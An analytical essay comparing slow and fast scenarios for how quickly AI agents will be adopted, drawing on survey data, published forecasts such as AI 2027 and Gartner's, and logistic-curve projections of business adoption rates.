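In a 2025 guide to their essay, published in their newsletter AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor object to counting access as adoption. Almost a year after OpenAI gave ChatGPT users "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of users chose one on any given day. Most American doctors say they use AI, but that includes transcribing dictated notes. The share who ask a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose only from 11% in 2023 to about 12% in 2024.

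The ChatGPT example also supports the fast scenario. When OpenAI released GPT-5 with a switch that chose the model automatically, use of thinking models rose dramatically, which had not happened in the year when users had to select them manually. A maker of accounting software could similarly switch on an agent for thousands of firms that would never have looked for one.

Coding is the hardest test of the slow scenario, because models are strongest there and few rules hold adoption back. Narayanan and Kapoor (2026), in *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t*, divide a developer's work into deciding what to build, building it, and delivering it, which includes checking the result and taking responsibility for it. They argue that agents have shortened only the building stage. Their main evidence is the GitHub study by Demirer and colleagues, in which agents increased lines of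 code eightfold but releases by only 30%.

They also cite research that puts coding at 9% to 61% of developers' time. If coding takes a share s of the time and becomes instant, output can rise at most by a factor of 1/(1 − s), which is 1.1 for the lowest estimate and 2.6 for the highest. Any further gain would require agents to take over deciding and delivering as well. Releases are also an uneven measure, since a release may contain one fix or a hundred.

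Narayanan and Kapoor expect most other professions to be better protected from the effects of AI agents than software, which has very few regulatory barriers. That is plausible for medicine and law but less convincing for customer service, where the law places few restrictions on AI agents and they already close many cases alone.

### The fast case

The AI Futures Project is best known for *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 in which AI takes over AI research and soon surpasses people at almost everything. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues moved the group's forecasts sharply earlier. They all now think a "superhuman AI researcher" will likely arrive in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. They define this roughly as AI good enough that a company would do better with AI researchers alone than with the world's best human researchers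 and no AI. They give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

Lifland and colleagues rely mainly on METR, which estimated that Anthropic is making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate and guessed that AI causes about 80% of the acceleration. They calculate from this that AI is speeding up progress 1.7 times, a level reached five months earlier than in the *AI 2027* scenario. They then use several methods to project when a superhuman researcher will arrive, and the results range from February 2027 to mid-2028. Most of these methods extrapolate recent trends at a few laboratories, so their agreement is weaker support than it seems. METR would also not be surprised if the total speed-up were as low as 1.3, in which case AI would be speeding up progress only about 1.2 times.

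A forecast that AI will be able to do all office work doesn't establish when insurers or law firms will use it. The fast scenario also requires an argument that adoption will quickly follow capability, and economists and AI researchers have offered two.

The fast scenario comes from economic models. In GATE, which Epoch AI released in 2025, investors buy computing power, which allows companies to train models that can do a larger share of the economy's tasks. Automated tasks raise output, and part of that output pays for more computing power. Tasks complement one another, so the ones that still need people hold growth back until AI can do them too. Growth then rises far above any historical rate. But the basic model has no delay for reorganising a firm, obtaining a licence or settling who is liable. GATE therefore shows how fast the economy could change if diffusion were not a constraint,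 but whether it is one is the point in dispute.

The model does show how much companies could spend on removing obstacles. American employers spend about $15 trillion a year on pay and benefits. If AI could do a tenth of that work, companies could spend hundreds of billions of dollars on connectors, insurance, lobbying and retraining and still save money. If obstacles shrink when enough money is at stake, historical lags are a poor guide to how quickly AI agents will spread.

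The second argument is that highly capable agents speed up their own adoption. In *Situational Awareness* (2024), former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that firms have to rebuild their work around a limited tool, but a "drop-in remote worker" could join a company like a new employee, reading the files, asking colleagues questions and learning the job. American employers hire about five million people a month, so they already have routines for giving newcomers access and instructions. Aschenbrenner expected adoption to jump when such agents arrived, because firms would skip the work of integrating weaker ones. On this view, a sector's low use of agents today is a poor predictor of its use two years from now.

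### Replies on both sides

Narayanan and Kapoor answer that many limits on AI lie outside the system, so AI can't remove them by improving its own design. A model that is better than any lawyer still can't sign a court filing, and a model that writes better models can't make an insurer cover a hospital's mistakes. For this reason, they barely discuss AI that improves itself, although they admit that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if it happens. They also think societies can choose to keep humans accountable, through law and shared norms, even after the technical reasons for doing so disappear.

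The comparison with hiring is also incomplete. A firm trusts a new employee partly because the employee can be dismissed, sued or struck off a professional register. None of these threats works on an agent, so the firm needs another way to assign blame, and the company that sells the agent is unlikely to accept blame voluntarily.

Critics of the slow scenario object to its comparison of AI with earlier technologies. *AI is Not Normal Technology* accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually "at first" but denies that this makes AI continuous with them. An agent can do part of the work of redesigning a factory around itself, which an electric motor couldn't. Second Thoughts reports another objection, that in becoming superhuman at coding, an AI may acquire general planning and self-control skills that let it advance in other fields without much feedback. If so, agents could get better at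 law or accounting before lawyers and accountants adopt the current ones.

A rule that a person must answer for the work also limits autonomy more than it limits the amount of work agents do. Suppose a legal matter takes a lawyer ten hours of preparation and one hour of review. If agents did all the preparation, the lawyer could sign eleven times as many matters, and the rule would still hold. The gain shrinks quickly if an agent's work takes longer to check than a colleague's. With five hours of review, the lawyer could sign only 2.2 times as many.

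The fast scenario is therefore more persuasive where the obstacle is preparation, such as organizing scattered records or writing down procedures, because better agents can do more of that work, while the slow scenario is more persuasive where the obstacle is permission. Both could be right about the same year. For example, agents could be able to do nearly all office work in 2028 while most clinics still require a physician to approve each prescription.

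### Forecasts with numbers

Most published forecasts predict how many firms or workers will use AI of any kind. Few concern agents, and fewer still concern autonomy. In 2025, the median forecast from the Forecasting Research Institute's panel of several hundred experts was that generative AI would assist 18% of American work hours in 2030, up from about 4% in late 2024. Gartner, a market research company, predicted in August 2025 that 40% of business applications would include task-specific agents by the end of 2026, up from less than 5%. Yotzov and colleagues asked the executives in their four-country survey about the next three years, and Bonney and colleagues report what American businesses told the Census Bureau about the next six months.

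These predictions cover different periods, so the table gives each as a speed on a logistic curve with a ceiling of 100%, measured as the yearly change in ln(P/(1 − P)).

| Who made the forecast | What it measures | From | To | Implied speed per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executives in four countries | Firms using AI | 69% | 75% within three years | 0.1 |
| Forecasting Research Institute panel | US work hours assisted by generative AI | 4% (late 2024) | 18% (2030) | 0.3 |
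| US businesses | Firms using AI | 18% | 22% within six months | 0.5 |
| Gartner | Business applications that include agents | under 5% (2025) | 40% (end of 2026) | at least 1.9 |

Change is fastest in the forecast about what software companies would ship, and slowest in the forecasts about executives' own firms and people's working hours. This order fits Narayanan and Kapoor's stages, since a company can add an agent to a product long before customers use it. But the comparison is loose, because Gartner also has a commercial interest in a fast-moving market, and the executives' forecast started from a figure so high that many of the remaining firms may never need AI.

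The expert panel may have been too cautious. In the survey by Bick et al., the share of work hours spent using generative AI rose from 4.1% in November 2024 to 5.7% in August 2025, a speed of nearly 0.5. At that speed, it would reach 18% around the middle of 2028.

Executives expect AI to have much larger effects than the few they have reported so far. On average, they predict that over the next three years it will raise productivity by 1.4% (2.25% among American executives) and cut employment at their firms by 0.7%. Employees instead expect it to raise employment by 0.5%. Even the executives' forecasts are modest, and fall far short of the automation of most office work.

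In an Anthropic survey of about 9,700 Claude users, linked to their usage records, over a third expected AI to be able to do most or nearly all of their work tasks within 12 months. Respondents estimated what AI could do entirely on its own, not what they or their employers would let it do. The sample leans towards people who already believe in the tools. Computer and mathematical workers made up about 30% of it, compared with 4% of American employment, and people who delegated more to Claude gave higher estimates.

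In that survey, people in occupations that AI already affects heavily, such as software engineering, and people in less affected ones, such as construction management, expected AI's ability to increase by about the same amount over the next year. If they are right, AI's ability will rise by similar amounts across sectors and coding will keep its lead. However, construction managers who use Claude often enough to enter the sample are unusual.

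Experts asked about human-level AI give much later dates than the AI Futures Project. Sarma and colleagues cite a large survey of AI researchers, whose median forecast was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for full automation of labour. They attribute the 69-year gap to the economic deployment that full automation requires, but the survey told respondents to ignore adoption in both cases and judge only feasibility. The main difference was that one question asked about tasks and the other about occupations, so much of the gap reflects wording rather than a forecast of slow diffusion. The survey also dates from 2023, before agents existed as products.

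### How earlier forecasts turned out

American businesses have been fairly good at predicting their own AI use six months ahead. The U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Evaluating Predictions of AI Use and Actual Use* summarises a comparison of plans and outcomes in the Census survey, where the average error was within 2 percentage points. That error is small now but would have been large in late 2023, when only about 4% of firms used AI. Accuracy varied greatly between industries.

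*AI Expectations and Outcomes*, the paper by Highfill and Samuels behind that summary, describes a learning curve. Firms at first adopted AI more slowly than they had planned, then briefly faster, and lately at about the expected rate. In the third quarter of 2023, businesses expected the share using AI to grow by more than a quarter within six months, but it grew by 14%, according to TechInformed, a technology news site. At the start of 2025, about 9% of firms planned to use AI within six months, and by the end of June actual use was in line with those plans, according to Allen.

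In the last quarter of 2025, over 20% of businesses expected to be using AI within six months, and just over 21% were. Only about 17.5% were using it when they made the forecast, so their plans were considerably more accurate than an assumption of no change. Firms in finance and professional services, the leading sectors, still underestimated their own growth in AI use and pulled ahead faster than they had planned. If they were running out of uses for AI, a forecaster would expect their growth to fall short of their plans.

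Businesses overall have since adopted AI at a higher rate than they expected. The U.S. Census Bureau reports that between 20% and 23% of businesses surveyed from December 2025 to May 2026 expected to use AI within six months. By early October, 24.6% were using it.

Firms' plans can also give early warning of a change in adoption. EIG, an American think tank, found that the share of firms expecting to use AI began to climb in August 2024, while actual use stayed on its earlier trend until about six months later. A similar question about agents, asked by sector, would probably give forecasters about six months' notice, but it would not help them forecast adoption in 2030.

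Businesses have been worse at predicting what AI would do for them. Highfill and Samuels compared the reasons firms gave for adopting AI in 2016–2018 with what happened later in their industries. Where more firms had wanted to automate labour, labour's contribution to growth did not fall by a statistically significant amount. The data were coarse and AI was much weaker then, but the result is a reason to trust executives' forecasts of whether they will use AI more than their forecast of a 1.4% productivity gain from it.

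Gartner's prediction falls due within weeks, and it will be hard to score because there is no agreed list of business applications and vendors decide for themselves what to call an agent. In June 2025, Gartner estimated that only about 130 of the thousands of companies claiming to sell agents really did, and it predicted that firms would cancel over 40% of agent projects by the end of 2027. In the same announcement, it said that 33% of business software would include agents by 2028. Two months later, it predicted 40% by 2026. The 40% figure counts applications that include an agent, whether or not any customer uses it.

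In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, the AI Futures Project's assessment of its own scenario, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated in February that measurable progress in 2025 had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. Later data raised the figure to about 75%, and by August the AI Futures Project put it at 70–90%. Second Thoughts pointed out that the 65% mostly reflected benchmark scores and data centre construction. "Uplift", the speed-up that AI gives to development work, was only 17% of what the scenario had predicted. Revenue at the leading laboratories was 80% of the predicted level and later exceeded it.

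METR's estimate suggests that the speed-up from AI has since gone from far behind the scenario to ahead of it. Less than three months earlier, the chance of so large an acceleration by November 2026 was below 4% even in the most aggressive version of METR's own model.

The group's dates have also moved a lot. In December 2025, the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full automation of coding three to five years later than its previous model had. About three months later, the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported that Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead writer of *AI 2027*, had moved his median for that milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028. By November, the whole group expected a harder milestone, the superhuman researcher, in 2027. Revising a forecast when the evidence changes is good practice, but planners who had relied on any one of these dates would have had to redo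 their plans within months.

Kokotajlo's earlier record suggests that AI capabilities are easier to predict than their effects on society. In 2021 he wrote *What 2026 Looks Like*, which Narayanan and Kapoor call eerily accurate about the technology. Kokotajlo has conceded that its predictions about social effects mostly got the direction wrong. Forecasts of how sectors will use agents are closer to predictions about social effects than to predictions about the technology.

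The slow case has no comparable record because it makes few numerical predictions with dates. When asked what the world would look like in 2027, Narayanan and Kapoor said it would be much like 2025. They argue that detailed scenarios make sense only to people who expect imminent superintelligence, and that policymakers should prepare to adapt instead. That may be wise advice for governments, but it gives hospitals and insurers no figures to plan around and makes the slow case hard to disprove. Bengio and colleagues are no more specific about capabilities, and consider it plausible that progress before 2030 will slow, continue at current rates or accelerate dramatically.

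### A projection with the logistic curve

A forecaster can project from a sector's own numbers without using either scenario, but the result depends heavily on which growth rate they borrow. The share of American businesses using AI rose from 17.3% in mid-November 2025 to 24.6% in early October 2026, according to the Census series that Kent Applied compiles. The Census Bureau's own range of 17–20% for December to May matches the series for those months.

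If the share of American businesses using AI, P, follows a logistic curve with a ceiling of 100%, then ln(P/(1 − P)) rises at a constant speed b. It rose from −1.56 to −1.12 in 0.88 years, so b is about 0.5 a year. It reaches zero when P is 50%, which at that speed would take a little over two years (1.12/0.5). Half of American businesses would then be using AI around the end of 2028.

Small changes in the data shift that date. The speed was about 0.43 from November to mid-May and about 0.60 from then until October. The share would reach 50% in the spring of 2029 at the first speed and in the late summer of 2028 at the second. Growth may be accelerating, as the fast case predicts, but noise in the survey could account for much of the difference. The two surveys since the Bureau changed its wording, at 24.2% and 25.0%, don't settle whether growth is accelerating.

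The ceiling is harder to estimate. If only half of businesses will ever have a use for AI, fitting a curve with a 50% ceiling to the same two points gives a speed of 0.69 instead of 0.5. This curve predicts 35% at the end of 2027 and 41% at the end of 2028, while the curve with a 100% ceiling predicts 38% and 50%. Census data would hardly distinguish the two curves for another year, although they imply very different economies.

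The other speed comes from OpenAI's legal and recruiting departments, where the average share of tokens from Codex rose from 20% to 75% in a month. That is a change of 2.5 in ln(P/(1 − P)), or about 30 a year, which is sixty times the Census speed.

The table applies both speeds to a sector where agents now have a 2% share, once with a ceiling of 100% and once with a ceiling of 30%.

| Time at the Census speed | Time at the OpenAI speed | Share with a ceiling of 100% | Share with a ceiling of 30% |
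|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 6 days | 3.3% | 3.2% |
| 3 years | 18 days | 8.4% | 7.3% |
| 5 years | 1 month | 20% | 14% |
| 10 years | 2 months | 75% | 27% |

With a ceiling of 100%, the sector would pass 50% in the autumn of 2034 at the Census speed and in about seven weeks at the OpenAI speed. No sensible forecaster would expect a whole sector to move at the OpenAI speed, but people do quote such rates from single companies as signs of what is coming everywhere.

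### Why the two speeds differ

The Census speed describes how quickly firms start using any AI, while the OpenAI figure describes how quickly people inside one firm shift their work to an agent after the firm has committed to it. The OpenAI figure also measures tokens, which can shift to an agent much faster than work does.

Both speeds can be right about the same sector. For example, 1,000 law firms might each go from almost no agent use to near their ceiling in three months, at the OpenAI speed. If their starting dates were spread over many years, as the Census curve implies, the sector average would climb at about 0.5 a year. At any moment, nearly every firm would either use agents for almost everything or hardly use them. The sector's pace would then depend almost entirely on when firms start.

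Codex use among engineers at OpenAI's customers grew at a speed between the two. Their average Codex share rose from 5% to 27% in five months, a logistic growth rate of about 4.7 a year. At that rate, a sector would go from 2% to 50% in roughly 10 months. The average combines firms starting to use Codex with firms deepening their use, so it is a better model for a sector than OpenAI's own staff. However, it covers only organisations that had already bought OpenAI's products, and only the occupation that Codex was built for.

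Even the adoption speed in the Census data may be too fast for autonomous work, because the data include firms that only use chatbots. Agents also need access to records and someone to answer for mistakes, so their adoption could be slower and level off at a lower point. But it could be faster, because a firm that already pays for AI can start using an agent without finding a new supplier.

### Evidence that would show which speed applies

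The most useful measurement would track the same firms over time, recording when an agent first acted without approval and what share of work agents did in each later month. The spread of first dates would show how quickly firms start, and the monthly shares would show how quickly each firm deepens its use. Each existing source covers only one of these. The Census has starting dates for AI in general, and OpenAI and Anthropic have data on depth of use among their own customers.

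Such records could test a prediction of the fast scenario. If capable agents speed up their own adoption, firms that start in 2027 should move from a first task to routine use faster than firms that started in 2025, even in sectors with messy records. If the later firms take just as long, the obstacle is probably something that better models don't remove. Firms that start in 2027 may also be faster because they had longer to prepare, so the comparison should match firms on the state of their records and systems at the start.

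The gap between the date an agent can reliably do a task and the date firms let it do the task alone would also help distinguish the two cases. This gap should shrink with each generation of models in the fast case, but stay roughly constant within a sector in the slow case and be longest in safety-critical work. Prescription renewals, small debt claims and capped payments are good tasks to watch, because a regulator or a company has to record the change from approving every action to checking a sample.

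A year of ordinary survey data can rule out very fast adoption, but it can't distinguish slow growth from none. In a sector with 2% adoption, growth at the Census speed would raise the share to 3.3% after a year. With 1,000 respondents in each survey, that difference is within the margin of error. At the speed of OpenAI's customers, the share would be above 50%, far outside that margin.
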